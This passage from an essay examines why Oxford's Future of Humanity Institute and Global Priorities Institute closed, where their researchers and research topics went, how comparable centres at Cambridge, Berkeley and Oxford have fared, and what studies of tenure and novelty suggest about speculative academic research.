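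The change of director may have mattered as much as the money. Vivalt had expected a busy few years in the job and left after about two. To replace her, GPI would have needed a senior academic willing to leave, or take leave from, a permanent post for an institute funded by grants. Good candidates may hesitate to apply until a large grant is renewed, while the funder may be waiting to learn who will be in charge. Nobody has said whether GPI searched for a successor. But Vivalt called Bales's appointment interim, so she apparently expected someone to follow him.

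Vivalt's strategy could also have made closure easier to accept. She described the economics and psychology teams at Oxford as "stubs" and expected GPI to have most of its effect through researchers elsewhere. She argued that academics are spread across many universities and that even GPI's postdoctoral researchers would eventually take jobs at other places. If most research on global priorities already happened outside Oxford, she saw that as a sign that the field had matured. The late version of GPI's staff page lists 16 researchers, four of them predoctoral, and 15 outside affiliates. Eleven of the affiliates were economists, compared with five people on GPI's own economics team.

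Vivalt's plan still relied on GPI to organise workshops, host visitors and discuss drafts, and no affiliate had a job that included doing this for everyone else. She did not conclude that the field no longer needed a centre, even though FHI had a habit of handing over topics once others had taken them up.

GPI's relations with the University are the hardest part to judge. The best evidence that they were good is that GPI could hire when FHI could not. It ran a hiring round in autumn 2020, the year the Faculty froze FHI's recruitment, and three new philosophers arrived between August 2021 and January 2022. It later recruited for psychology and AI as well. Judging by its staff page, GPI was about as large near the end as in 2021, so the Faculty does not seem to have restricted its hiring as it did FHI's.

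Good relations in 2021 don't rule out trouble in 2025. The Uehiro Centre gained independence from the Faculty in February 2024, FHI closed two months later, and GPI had closed by August 2025. The Faculty may have wanted to host fewer externally funded centres. But the Faculty may also have had nothing to do with GPI's closure, since the Uehiro Centre left on good terms and with a new gift.

The forum user barkbellowroar described GPI's closure as a big change after FTX. The scandal made close ties with effective altruism more awkward for a university. In February 2023 the careers charity 80,000 Hours removed from its website a statement that it was affiliated with FHI and GPI, though it did not say why. But after FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy made two more awards to GPI, worth about £4.5m in total, and GPI stayed open for more than two and a half years, so any effect on its closure must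 have been slow or indirect.

Several of these explanations could be true at once. Having an acting director, no new large grant and contracts that all ended within a year or so would have been enough to close GPI, even if everyone involved wished it well. This is a guess, and the public evidence fits a deliberate decision by the funder, the Faculty or GPI itself about equally well.

### Had GPI shown how to survive at Oxford?

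When FHI closed, some people saw GPI as proof that things could have gone differently. In the comments on *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern called GPI the closest thing to FHI left at Oxford and thought it worth asking how it seemed to have "navigated Oxford better". Before the closure, a former FHI employee had written online that GPI had the same department, offices and some of the same funders as FHI, and that as far as he knew it could still recruit. Someone else claimed that GPI could do so only by hiring through an outside foundation, but the former employee believed that nearly all of GPI's staff worked for the University.

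This comparison is still good evidence about the freeze. The Faculty allowed outside money, short contracts and research on the far future at GPI while it was stopping them at FHI, so it did not object to them in principle. But the two institutes also differed in other ways. GPI was smaller and grew more gradually, it mostly hired people with conventional doctorates, and a professor of the Faculty directed it in its first years. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much GPI's journal articles helped.

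It was also too early to say that GPI had survived, since it was only six years old in April 2024. At that age, FHI had a sympathetic funder in the Martin School, which was about to give it a second large grant, and its worst conflicts with the Faculty were still years away. Comparing the two at the same age would have given little reason to predict that GPI would last longer, and FHI lasted more than twice as long.

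GPI's strategy could win the respect of other academics, but a paper in *Ethics* brings an institute no income, and GPI had no undergraduates whose fees could support a permanent post. The University could have made some of GPI's posts permanent if it had valued the research enough, but there is no public sign that it considered this. GPI therefore depended on grants as completely as FHI did, even though academics in its field could readily recognise and judge its work.

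If the Faculty refused to extend GPI's contracts, even ten papers in the best journals did not protect it. If GPI instead closed because it ran out of money or leaders, it may have been right about how to work with a philosophy faculty but still had no way to fund itself.

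## Where did the people and the research go?

According to the closing statement that Toby Ord put on the Future of Humanity Institute's website, topics that once struggled "at the margins of a single philosophy department" are now the business of leading AI labs, government agencies, nonprofits and specialised academic centres. This is largely true of FHI's work on artificial intelligence. For several other subjects it was already doubtful in April 2024, and it became more doubtful when GPI closed fifteen months later.

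### Where the researchers work now

Toby Ord stayed at Oxford and is a senior researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, according to its page *Dr Toby Ord*. The Initiative is part of the Oxford Martin School, which supported FHI in its early years. Hilary Greaves, GPI's first director, was already an Oxford professor, so her job probably did not depend on the institute's grants.

Nick Bostrom left university life. "I feel I've had my fill of academia," he told Ough. On his website, he describes himself as the founder and principal researcher of the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a nonprofit. Macrostrategy is the study of how present choices affect the very long run, but he writes that he now thinks mostly about AI. In February 2026, a user of the online forum LessWrong linked to a piece by Bostrom on the best time to build superintelligence.

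Several people from both institutes went to Forethought, a nonprofit in Oxford that is not affiliated with the University. Forethought lists William MacAskill, formerly of GPI, as a senior research fellow, and its *Toby Ord* names Ord as an affiliate. Ough reports that Fin Moorhouse, a former FHI research scholar, also joined. Forethought's *Our research* lists Owen Cotton-Barratt, who built the Research Scholars Programme, as an author.

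Anders Sandberg moved to less secure work. He joined the Mimir Center in Stockholm, where Ough expected him to have as varied a brief as at FHI. The Institute for Futures Studies' *The Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research* dates the project to 2023–2025, with funding through an organisation called Effective Giving. Its former leader, Karim Jebari, already refers to it in the past tense in *Karim Jebari*. Sandberg also led a study of the ultimate limits of technology, funded by the Sätila Foundation, which the institute's *The technology futures and limits project* lists as lasting one year, 2025.

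Sandberg still has a place in Stockholm because the Institute for Futures Studies, a foundation that dates from 1973, has continued after its individual projects ended. It has since set up PRESCIENT, a centre to forecast the social effects of new technologies, and Sandberg is one of the centre's researchers. PRESCIENT plans to produce forecasts, policy advice and working prototypes. It looks decades ahead, a much shorter view than in *Grand Futures*, Sandberg's long-awaited book on the physical limits of what civilisations can achieve.

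AI companies recruited some FHI researchers well before the closure. Jan Leike led alignment research at OpenAI and had moved to Anthropic by November 2024, according to Ough. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a start-up, which ReligionLink's *Stuart Armstrong* names as Aligned AI. Eric Drexler was still working on AI governance and strategy when Ough wrote, according to Ough, who does not name an employer.

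There is less evidence about moves into government. Ough writes that dozens of FHI alumni work in AI companies, think tanks and government agencies, but does not say how many work in each.

GPI's staff are harder to trace than FHI's because the institute's closing page lists destinations for its predoctoral fellows but not for its researchers. The researchers still had work to finish. Andreas Mogensen had written or co-written eight of the working papers on the final list, and Elliott Thornley four. GPI's papers commonly took years to reach a journal, so finishing these will depend on whether the researchers' next employers give them time for such subjects.

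### The Centre for the Governance of AI outside Oxford

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is the best available test of what FHI might have gained by leaving the University. By its own account, GovAI began at Yale in 2016 under Allan Dafoe, became an Oxford centre in 2018, and left in 2021, when Ben Garfinkel took over as its head. It was not fully independent at first, because it had moved from the University to a charitable host, though a much more sympathetic one. An undated GovAI policy reserves some decisions for the trustees of "EV", apparently Effective Ventures, the charity that also passed on grants to GPI.

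The move solved the problems that had driven the team out. GovAI's *Team* lists at least twenty people in 2026, including research fellows, visiting fellows and a full set of managers. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants worth $2,995,207 in February 2025, three months after an earlier award, according to Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)*. That is roughly twice FHI's entire yearly budget at the start of 2017, although the grants may cover more than one year.

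GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which is partly meant for donors, calls 2025 the organisation's most productive research year yet. The destinations of its trainees are more concrete evidence than this self-assessment. In 2025 they included Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

GovAI seems to have lost surprisingly little. FHI's staff had been reluctant to give up their association with Oxford, but GovAI regained much of it through its people. Researchers can apparently hold Oxford posts while working for an independent employer. Robert Trager, who leads GovAI's work on international governance, also co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Garfinkel has a research post. Ord sits on GovAI's board.

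Dafoe became head of long-term AI strategy and governance at DeepMind while chairing GovAI's advisory board. GovAI's policy is to ask people to withdraw from decisions in which they have a moderate or strong conflict of interest, but an institute that studies how to govern AI companies still has reason to worry when a senior employee of one chairs its advisory board. University centres can have the same problem, though they usually have a faculty or research office to review such arrangements from outside.

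GovAI has also moved closer to the people it advises, preparing private analysis for governments and companies as well as publishing research. The plans for 2026 in its report include a larger presence in Washington and training for careers outside research and policy. These plans are sensible for an organisation that wants to influence decisions this year, but they leave less room for researchers to spend eighteen months finding out whether a strange question makes sense.

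GovAI's success is only limited evidence about FHI's prospects. The GovAI team left with one subject, AI governance, just before governments and foundations began to want a lot of work on it. FHI would have had to find donors for that subject and also for others, such as alien life.

### Subjects with money behind them

AI governance is now the safest of the old research lines, because if any one group closed, its staff would have several others to apply to. The work has returned to Oxford through the Martin School's initiative, whose staff include lawyers and computer scientists. The school's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026) describes the initiative's purpose as helping governments and institutions respond to advanced AI. Other organisations are growing quickly. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* reports that this institute for law and AI grew from 20 to 28 staff in a year and had 9.5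 times as many applications for its seasonal fellowship.

Technical alignment has moved even further from its beginnings. Ough credits Leike and Paul Christiano, who had both spent time at FHI, with helping to create reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method uses people's comparisons of a model's answers to train it towards the answers they prefer. Every major language model came to rely on it. Owain Evans and two FHI research scholars also built a test of whether models answer truthfully, and large developers still used it when Ough wrote.

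Governments now pay for some of this research. For example, the UK AI Security Institute supports a project on a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what sort of model the training will produce.

Conceptual work on alignment, which was closer to FHI's own strengths, has a smaller base. Cotton-Barratt describes it as working out what people should aim for and how they might get there, as distinct from running experiments or making a particular system safer. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity, has an experimental stream and a conceptual one, which studies ways for AI systems to bargain that would leave no party worse off. A newer nonprofit, Resolution, is trying several approaches that its founders consider neglected. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told Reed (2026) that nobody has a strong argument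 that the companies' plans will work. If Irving is right, researchers with large alignment budgets have not yet answered the question that worried FHI, whether safety methods would still work for systems more capable than people.

### Subjects that depend on a few people

Research on digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have experiences or interests, was growing fast when GPI closed. FHI's selection of key papers has three works on the subject, while GPI's final list has fifteen, nearly all from 2024 or 2025. Lucius Caviola or Bradford Saad wrote or co-wrote ten of those fifteen. Some people worked at both institutes. Patrick Butlin, for example, led the 2023 report on consciousness in AI that FHI counts among its key papers, then continued the work at GPI.

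Researchers elsewhere also study digital minds. "Taking AI Welfare Seriously" had ten authors, of whom only Butlin was from GPI. Noemi Dreksler of GovAI led a survey, with Caviola and others, of what AI researchers and the public believe about experience in machines. Forethought includes the rights of digital minds among the problems it studies. Still, the field is small enough that the same names recur from paper to paper, so one or two career changes could slow it noticeably.

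Decision theory and population ethics, which asks how to compare futures with different numbers of people, are more ordinary academic fields. Philosophers and economists can work on them in normal university jobs, and many of GPI's outside contributors already did. Walter Bossert, Susumu Cato and Kohei Kamaga, who were not on GPI's staff, contributed two papers on population ethics in its last year. The Stockholm institute has several specialists, including Krister Bykvist, who wrote *Moral Uncertainty* with MacAskill and Ord.

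Some older research topics have also continued at new organisations. In 2011 Bostrom published a long paper on infinite ethics. If the universe contains infinitely many happy and unhappy people, then adding any finite amount of happiness leaves the total unchanged, and some theories seem to imply that nothing anyone does matters. Ord published "Evaluating the Infinite" in September 2025, and it appears on Forethought's website beside his articles on AI. The topic survives there because Ord cares about it, since an organisation set up to prepare for advanced AI is unlikely to have hired someone to study infinity.

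General research on existential risk is more exposed, at least where it has no connection to a technology that somebody wants to regulate. In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that history can make some dangers look less likely than they are, because nobody can look back on a catastrophe that would have prevented them from existing. They called this effect the "anthropic shadow". Teruji Thomas of GPI disputed the idea in "Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow", which was still a working paper when the institute closed. Insurers, AI companies and ministries have little reason to pay someone to settle the dispute, although the answer affects how reassuring humanity's survival so far should be.

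Bostrom and Sandberg still work on the broadest questions about the long-term future, largely as individuals, Bostrom through a nonprofit he founded and Sandberg on a succession of projects. Forethought also works on these questions and is the nearest thing to a successor institute. Its newsletter, ForeWord (2026), includes the titles "Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?" and "Can Liberal Democracy Survive AGI?", where AGI means AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Another Forethought paper is about whether the first power to reach outer space could shut everyone else out.

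Forethought works on big questions, but most of them start from AI, whereas only about a third of the key papers on FHI's website are about AI safety, AI governance or digital minds. Forethought's narrower focus may well be right for 2026, when AI is changing quickly, but a young researcher with an important idea about something else now has fewer places to pursue it.

The Faculty of Philosophy also remained interested in large questions about AI. Within four months of FHI's closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same Faculty, promising "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. Ough assumes the lab was meant to replace FHI, though he notes that it had entirely new staff and paid far more attention to classical philosophy.

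### Did the closures cost much?

Ord was calm about the loss in his eulogy for FHI. He said the institute had lasted far longer than its original three years and its offspring were alive and well. Perhaps nothing would replace that particular kind of organisation, he said, and perhaps that was acceptable. Bostrom similarly writes that this kind of work now has a much broader base of support, so FHI "essentially served its purpose".

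Both men had good reason to find this argument comforting, but it also has merit. FHI worked by starting subjects and handing them on to others, and by 2024 it had handed on its two largest. Sandberg, who thought FHI could have achieved far more, also wrote in his final report that organisations can lose their purpose and go on spending money that others could use better. Carla Cremer's criticisms of FHI also support the argument. If much of its research was poor, as she believes, its closure freed talented people to do something better.

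Others think the successors have not replaced everything that was lost. Cotton-Barratt, whose resignation letter had been very critical, told Ough in 2024 that "the world has lost somewhere special". Ough judges that none of the surviving organisations is half as productive of philosophical ideas as FHI was. Sandberg compares FHI to the cafés of 1920s Vienna and the laboratory Xerox PARC, where clever people exchanged ideas and had the means to act on them. Some admirers have proposed an "FHI of the West" in Berkeley, California.

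Ord may be right about the subjects and Cotton-Barratt about the place. In 2026, people are working on almost everything FHI had identified as important. But FHI's most unusual skill was finding new subjects before they had a literature, a regulator or a product. Most of its successors already have a subject, and their funders expect them to stick to it. Nobody can count the topics FHI would have opened up without the freeze that began in 2020, so the size of this loss is a matter of judgement.

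Ough thinks that without FHI, the world would still have invented AI governance and accepted the possibility of digital sentience, but later and with fewer trained people. A five-year delay could matter a great deal for a technology that changes every few months, though it matters little for a paper on the age of civilisations.

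## How have similar university centres fared?

FHI and GPI had so much in common that the causes of both closures may have been specific to Oxford. Other university centres have studied some of the same questions, and most of them are still open. The cases are not fully separate, because some of the same people were involved in more than one. *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) announced a centre with one branch at Oxford under Bostrom and another at Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who soon had his own centre.

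### Two centres at Cambridge

The philosopher Huw Price, the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. Its first postdoctoral researchers started only in September 2015. CSER's website describes a full-time team of fourteen who study biological, environmental and AI risks, and how to manage extreme technological risk in general. FHI was concerned with most of the same risks, but CSER puts more emphasis on managing them.

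CSER also depends on donors, even to fund its director. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* describes a $1m grant that helped CSER fund a director for five years, and says CSER could not have recruited one without it. The historian Matthew Connelly took the job in July 2023. By 2026, the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* listed Sonja Amadae as director, so CSER had changed directors before the five years were up, while GPI had closed within a year of a similar change.

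The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which studies the nature, ethics and effects of AI, began with much more secure funding. It opened in October 2016 with £10m over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, according to Price's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. That is £1m a year, less than a quarter of what FHI could expect annually from its 2018 grant, but for more than three times as long. CFI could appoint a researcher for three years and, if the project failed, still have money to try something else.

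The grant's ten years ended in autumn 2026, unless the trust allowed extra time. The centre now appears on the University of Cambridge's fundraising website, where *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* still lists branches at Imperial College London and Berkeley but no longer lists one at Oxford. CFI has lasted as long as its first grant, and only now has to show that it can continue without its founding donor.

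In November 2023, Cambridge put both centres and a newer one, the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, into a single Institute for Technology and Humanity. The university said that managing powerful technologies takes knowledge of history, politics, psychology and ethics as well as of the technologies themselves. The centres kept their names and directors. The institute lists 53 people, including administrators, and does both teaching and research, according to *Institute for Technology and Humanity, University of Cambridge*. Teaching can bring in fees and gives a university a practical reason to keep staff when a grant ends.

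CFI also divides the work of running the centre. Rachel Adams is executive director, while Stephen Cave is academic director and co-directs the whole institute. FHI's senior staff considered a similar division, with a chief executive working alongside Bostrom, but only once the institute was in trouble. Cave had also spent nearly a decade as a policy adviser and diplomat at the Foreign Office, which was useful experience for dealing with a large bureaucracy.

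Most of CFI's researchers are still research fellows or research associates, but the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff* also lists Christoph Winter, a University Assistant Professor of Law and AI. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, a staff list from Cambridge's science-policy centre, CSaP, lists Charlotte Hammer as an assistant professor working on health security. Assistant professor is an ordinary academic rank that often leads to permanent employment at Cambridge, although either post could be fixed-term.

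The grouping probably makes all three centres safer in the short run, because they can share administrators and none has to defend itself alone. It could also make a closure easier. If CSER's grants ran out, Cambridge could move a few people to other parts of the institute and drop the name without much public notice.

### Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI

Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is the most useful comparison with the Oxford institutes because it had the same main funder. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* records a founding grant of $5,555,550 over five years. By June 2022 Open Philanthropy had given CHAI more than $17.1m, according to EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. That is broadly similar to its totals for FHI and GPI, but CHAI has not closed.

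CHAI belongs to the Berkeley AI Research Lab, where AI is an accepted subject, but its aims are still ambitious. Russell wants AI systems that people can prove to be beneficial, in unexpected situations as well as familiar ones. One line of work treats a person and a machine as partners in a game. Only the person knows the goal, so the machine has to learn it from imperfect instructions.

CHAI turns much of this into results that computer scientists can check. For example, its researchers beat Go programs stronger than any human player, using a strategy that Russell calls silly and that no human would fall for. Sceptics can check this result by replaying the games. It supports the broad and speculative worry that a system can perform brilliantly without understanding its task.

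CHAI's staffing also differs from FHI's. In the year to April 2023, CHAI's student researchers published 32 papers and four students finished doctorates (Russell, 2023, *Progress Report*). The four graduates went on to DeepMind, Carnegie Mellon, a research post at Berkeley and a new AI safety company. When a doctoral student leaves after five years, the university counts it as a success and admits another. FHI lost people at least as often, but the Faculty of Philosophy had to agree to fill each vacancy.

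Adam Gleave, one of those four students, had earlier been a manager of a fund that supports work on long-term risks. In EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), he called CHAI the only academic lab with a critical mass of people in technical AI safety. He was not a neutral judge, but his reasons were sensible. Such a lab lets students who already care about safety work on it during their doctorates rather than afterwards, and it can attract others who have never heard of effective altruism.

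The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is still active and invited about 250 people to its tenth annual workshop, in June 2026 (CHAI, 2026). The call for posters covered AI ethics and governance as well as established fields such as formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a program behaves as intended.

### Two neighbours at Oxford

Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy has also housed centres that did well. In 2019 the American financier Stephen Schwarzman gave the University £150m for a humanities building and an Institute for Ethics in AI. The institute joined the faculty, and its first director, John Tasioulas, also held a professorship. The gift helped to pay for associate professors who teach undergraduates and hold college fellowships. They study issues such as fairness, democracy and human rights, mostly in relation to AI systems that exist or soon will.

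In 2019, the Faculty was about to gain a second centre concerned with AI, with its own donor and posts that fitted Oxford's usual pattern. This may have made FHI seem less necessary, but nobody has produced evidence that the Faculty compared the two, and they did very different research.

A Japanese foundation had reliably supported the Uehiro Centre for more than twenty years by the time the centre became independent of the Faculty, as FHI was closing. The foundation had also endowed the chair held by the centre's founding director, Julian Savulescu.

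The centre won its independence even though Savulescu's work was controversial. He has argued since 2001 that parents who can choose between embryos should pick the one likely to have the best life, a claim as provocative as most of what FHI published. He made the argument in academic journals, in a branch of ethics that philosophers already recognised, and from a post that did not depend on further grants.

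### What goes with survival

The Mimir Center in Stockholm, which Sandberg joined after FHI, also appears to have closed, although its host was a research foundation, not a university.

In this table, the ratings of how speculative each centre's work is are rough judgements.

| Centre and start | Host | Main money and its term | Permanent posts | Director a professor? | How speculative | Late 2026 |
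|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI, 2005 | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy | Martin School, then Open Philanthropy; two to six years at a time | hardly any beyond the director's | yes | very | closed in 2024 |
| GPI, 2018 | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy | Open Philanthropy; up to five years at a time | none of its own | an Oxford professor until 2022 | high, in academic form | closed in 2025 |
| Mimir Center, 2023 | Institute for Futures Studies, Stockholm | Effective Giving; about three years | none known | no | high | apparently ended in 2025 |
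| CSER, 2012 | Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity | various donors; five years for the director | possibly one | listed as one | fairly high | open |
| CFI, 2016 | Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity | Leverhulme Trust; ten years | possibly one | equivalent grade | moderate | open, with its first grant ending |
| CHAI, 2016 | Berkeley AI Research Lab | Open Philanthropy; five years, then more | its professors' university posts | yes | moderate | open |
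| Institute for Ethics in AI, 2019 | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy | one very large gift | yes | first director was | fairly low | open |
| Uehiro Centre, 2003 | Oxford's Humanities Division, formerly the Faculty | Uehiro Foundation; over twenty years | an endowed chair | founding director was | moderate | open |

FHI had a professor in charge throughout and still closed, so having one is not enough to keep a centre open. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley has remained open with Open Philanthropy's money, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) has studied human extinction at Cambridge for fourteen years. Neither that funding nor that subject necessarily leads a centre to close.

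The surviving centres have closer ties to the ordinary work of a university. They train doctoral students, belong to an institute that teaches, or have posts that the university has promised to keep. Closing any of them would mean dealing with students, permanent staff or a donor's endowment, whereas Oxford could close FHI and GPI by letting contracts run out. But universities probably offer such ties to centres they already value, so the ties may partly reflect that preference rather than explain why the centres survived. The centres without such ties also did the most speculative work, and eight cases are too few to separate the two effects.

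Chance could also produce a pattern like this. There are 56 ways to pick three centres out of eight, so a feature shared by exactly three of them would match the three closures by luck one time in 56. Someone who checks a dozen unrelated features of this kind has about a one-in-five chance of finding at least one match. The eight centres are also not a random sample, because small centres that close quietly rarely attract attention.

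Most of the five centres still open are also young. Only Uehiro has lasted longer than FHI, which ran for almost nineteen years. CHAI and CFI are ten years old. At that age, FHI had just published *Superintelligence* and had yet to receive its largest grants.

### Does survival cost originality?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks some centres have survived at the expense of their ideas. In the discussion of Sandberg's final report, he wrote that he had seen organisations in FHI's position give in to pressure and become a "hollow shell of political correctness and vapid ideas". He meant CSER and CFI, and he wished neither existed. He thought Bostrom had refused to compromise and had kept FHI independent for longer than anyone else in a similar position had managed. Habryka would have liked FHI to resist Oxford harder, even if that meant closing sooner, because it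 lost its coherence over years of decline.

He gave no examples there, but he had set out some of his reasons in EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019), when he helped to manage the same fund as Gleave. The fund was giving $75,080 for Jess Whittlestone, a researcher on AI policy, to work at CFI. Habryka therefore reviewed an article in which Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh urged people concerned with AI's near-term and long-term effects to work together. He made three main objections:

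- The article put large-scale job losses in the same category as losing control of superhuman AI, then took its concrete examples from the less extreme end.
- It suggested that rules requiring AI systems to be explainable could steer research, although nobody knew how to define explainability well enough to regulate it.
- It tied long-term risks to arguments that already divided people politically, which could make cooperation on those risks harder.

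The first objection is fair, because a reader of the article could easily miss why Bostrom was worried. But Habryka read the article as diplomacy, and a short appeal for cooperation is a poor sample of anyone's original research. He conceded that the article could not justify his verdict on two centres, and in 2024 he said he had changed his mind about some of the review.

The same review contains evidence against his charge. Habryka praised the Cambridge centres for giving researchers posts with little institutional oversight and a chance to explore many topics. He expected Whittlestone to have more freedom at CFI than most other funding would allow her. If so, somebody at CFI had got on well enough with Cambridge to protect its researchers from interference, as Bostrom had wanted to do at Oxford.

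Habryka gives a plausible account of how accommodation could do harm. He thinks people who need money or approval from outsiders tend to choose work that outsiders can judge quickly, and that this reduces innovation. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who complained that Stuart Armstrong's paper on interruptible agents had lost its caveats and its account of what remained unsolved to get into a mainstream publication. But Armstrong worked at FHI, so if Yudkowsky was right, FHI's independence from its Faculty did not protect it from pressure to satisfy academic reviewers.

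Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that Habryka was conflating three largely unrelated things: holding on to an intellectual vision, following the host's procedures, and staying on good terms with its staff. He argued that a centre that intends to do strange research should try to be easy to deal with in other ways. When he arrived at FHI in 2011, his colleagues regarded the Faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting him monthly and found that FHI could do nearly everything it wanted without anyone giving up a research topic, sometimes by following a process it had been ignoring.

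This is a good answer to the claim that FHI had to fight its hosts to think freely. It is less convincing about what kind of person founds such an institute. Ó hÉigeartaigh admits that Bostrom's stubbornness contributed both to FHI's independence and to its trouble with the Faculty, and wishes only that Bostrom had been more selective about when to use it. People who are both that stubborn and that selective may be rare. A centre could hire a diplomatic manager, but the director would have to let the manager give way on matters the director cares about.

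Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of Cambridge also gives Habryka some indirect support. Ó hÉigeartaigh was too junior to lead CSER as Bostrom led FHI, and he answered to a board of senior professors, most of whom had not worked in the field. By 2015 he saw that this might limit his intellectual influence, and he considered resigning until Bostrom persuaded him to stay. A centre's research can thus become more conventional because conventional academics govern it, even if its staff have not surrendered to anybody. Sandberg welcomed the differences between centres and hoped for more organisations like FHI "but not thinking alike", naming CSER first.

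Neither man is a detached observer. Habryka had helped to decide which researchers deserved grants. Ó hÉigeartaigh directs an AI programme at Cambridge and works with both centres, according to his forum profile (Sean_o_h). He said that his position limited what he could say about them. After talking to former FHI staff, Habryka accepted that FHI's lack of empathy and practicality towards Oxford had harmed both sides, but he did not withdraw his criticism of the Cambridge centres.

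The records of FHI's disputes with the Faculty would be the most direct evidence. Someone could sort the disputes into those about the content of the research and those only about how FHI was run. The known quarrels over email accounts, grants and risk assessments fit Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. Hiring is harder to classify, because a rule that blocks candidates without conventional careers can change which ideas a centre has, even if the people who apply the rule never read the centre's papers. At Cambridge, the most useful records would show which topics researchers proposed and then dropped or toned down, and why.

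To compare the research itself carefully, one could draw papers at random from each centre, remove the names, and ask judges from several disciplines how original each paper was when it appeared. Counting famous concepts would be easier, but it would favour FHI, since many of the people counting learned their vocabulary there. One should also run the comparison with and without Bostrom's papers. If FHI's lead disappeared without them, its originality would have come mainly from him and had little to do with its quarrels with Oxford.

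Cambridge's 2023 reorganisation offers another test. If Habryka is right, CSER's new projects should have become more conventional since it joined the larger institute, compared with its earlier work and with similar centres that did not merge. Papers often take years to appear, so projects started since the merger would be better evidence than recent publications.

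## What helps and hinders speculative, long-term research in universities?

Studies of how science works use far larger samples than eight university centres, including one of about a million papers. Most of their data come from medicine and the natural sciences, so the results don't always apply to philosophy. But the studies test several beliefs that FHI's former staff held about universities, and the evidence supports some of them more than others.

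### Permanent jobs and doctoral students

A permanent job, known in the US as tenure, may be the most useful thing a university can offer a researcher with an unusual idea. New professors have a fixed number of years to earn tenure, and must leave if they don't get it. Tenure could encourage them to take more risks, since they would no longer lose their job over a failed project, but it could also lead them to work less hard.

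In *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024), Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues followed 12,611 American academics in 15 disciplines from five years before tenure to five years after. They counted a paper as novel if its references combined earlier work in unusual ways, and as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited papers in its subfield and year. After tenure, novel papers became more common and hits became rarer. About two-thirds of the academics took up at least one new topic, but almost none dropped all their old ones. Very few stopped publishing, although output fell in economics, mathematics and other fields that do not rely on laboratories.

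This is roughly what one would expect if people with secure jobs take more risks. However, the study shows only a correlation, and novelty rose gradually instead of jumping in the year of tenure. The study also left out the humanities. British universities stopped granting formal tenure to new staff in the late 1980s, but a permanent post at Oxford still gives much of the same protection. Almost nobody at FHI or GPI got such a post from the institute, and FHI wanted researchers on two- or three-year contracts to be as bold as tenured professors.

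Universities also have doctoral students, who can spend three to five years on one problem. Their supervisors teach them methods as well as conclusions, which helps a new subject outlast its founders. But students need jobs afterwards, so choosing a subject with no journals or vacancies is much riskier for them than for a supervisor with a permanent post. A respected university's name helps them find work, as it helped FHI in its dealings with governments.

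### Work that falls between disciplines

Universities mostly leave disciplines to judge the quality of research, which could harm interdisciplinary work. *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) tested this with all 18,476 proposals submitted to an Australian government scheme over five years. The scheme covers every field, including the arts and humanities, and funded 15–20% of proposals a year.

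Applicants had to choose from 1,238 research fields and say what percentage of the project belonged to each. Bromham and her colleagues turned these answers into a score from 0 to 1, using a measure that ecologists had developed for biodiversity. A project split evenly between biology and art scores higher than one split between biochemistry and genetics, because the fields are further apart. The fitted relationship between the score *d* and the chance *p* of funding was:

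ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −1.355 − 0.403*d*

A proposal in a single field has an estimated 20.5% chance of funding, compared with 14.7% for one with the maximum interdisciplinarity score and 17.4% for one halfway between. The penalty appeared in nearly all fields, and it remained when Bromham and colleagues accounted for the applicants' universities. Reviewers may have been unable to judge every part of an interdisciplinary project, or such projects may have been weaker on average, and the data don't show which.

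Even if the penalty in grant review is unfair, it is modest, since a centre could offset it by submitting about 40% more applications. FHI's difficulty hiring senior people from other disciplines was a much bigger problem, so hiring rules probably hinder interdisciplinary centres more than grant reviewers' preferences do. Departments normally appoint people who can teach their courses and whose work their members can assess, so a philosophy department might consider a biologist who would be excellent at FHI a poor use of a post.

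### Slow recognition

Unusual work can succeed too late to help the person who did it. In *Bias against novelty in science* (2016, later published in *Research Policy* in 2017), Wang, Veugelers and Stephan traced fourteen years of citations to 1,056,936 articles from 2001. They counted an article as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant subjects. Only 11% of the articles met this definition.

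Highly novel articles had 40% higher odds of being among the 1% most cited in their field and year than comparable articles with no new combinations. That raises the chance from about 1% to about 1.4%, so nearly all highly novel articles still didn't reach the top 1%. They also appeared in less prestigious journals, with an average impact factor 18% lower. In the first three years, they were less likely than other articles to be among the most cited, and they gained an advantage only in the fourth year. Moderately novel articles took at least nine years to gain one.

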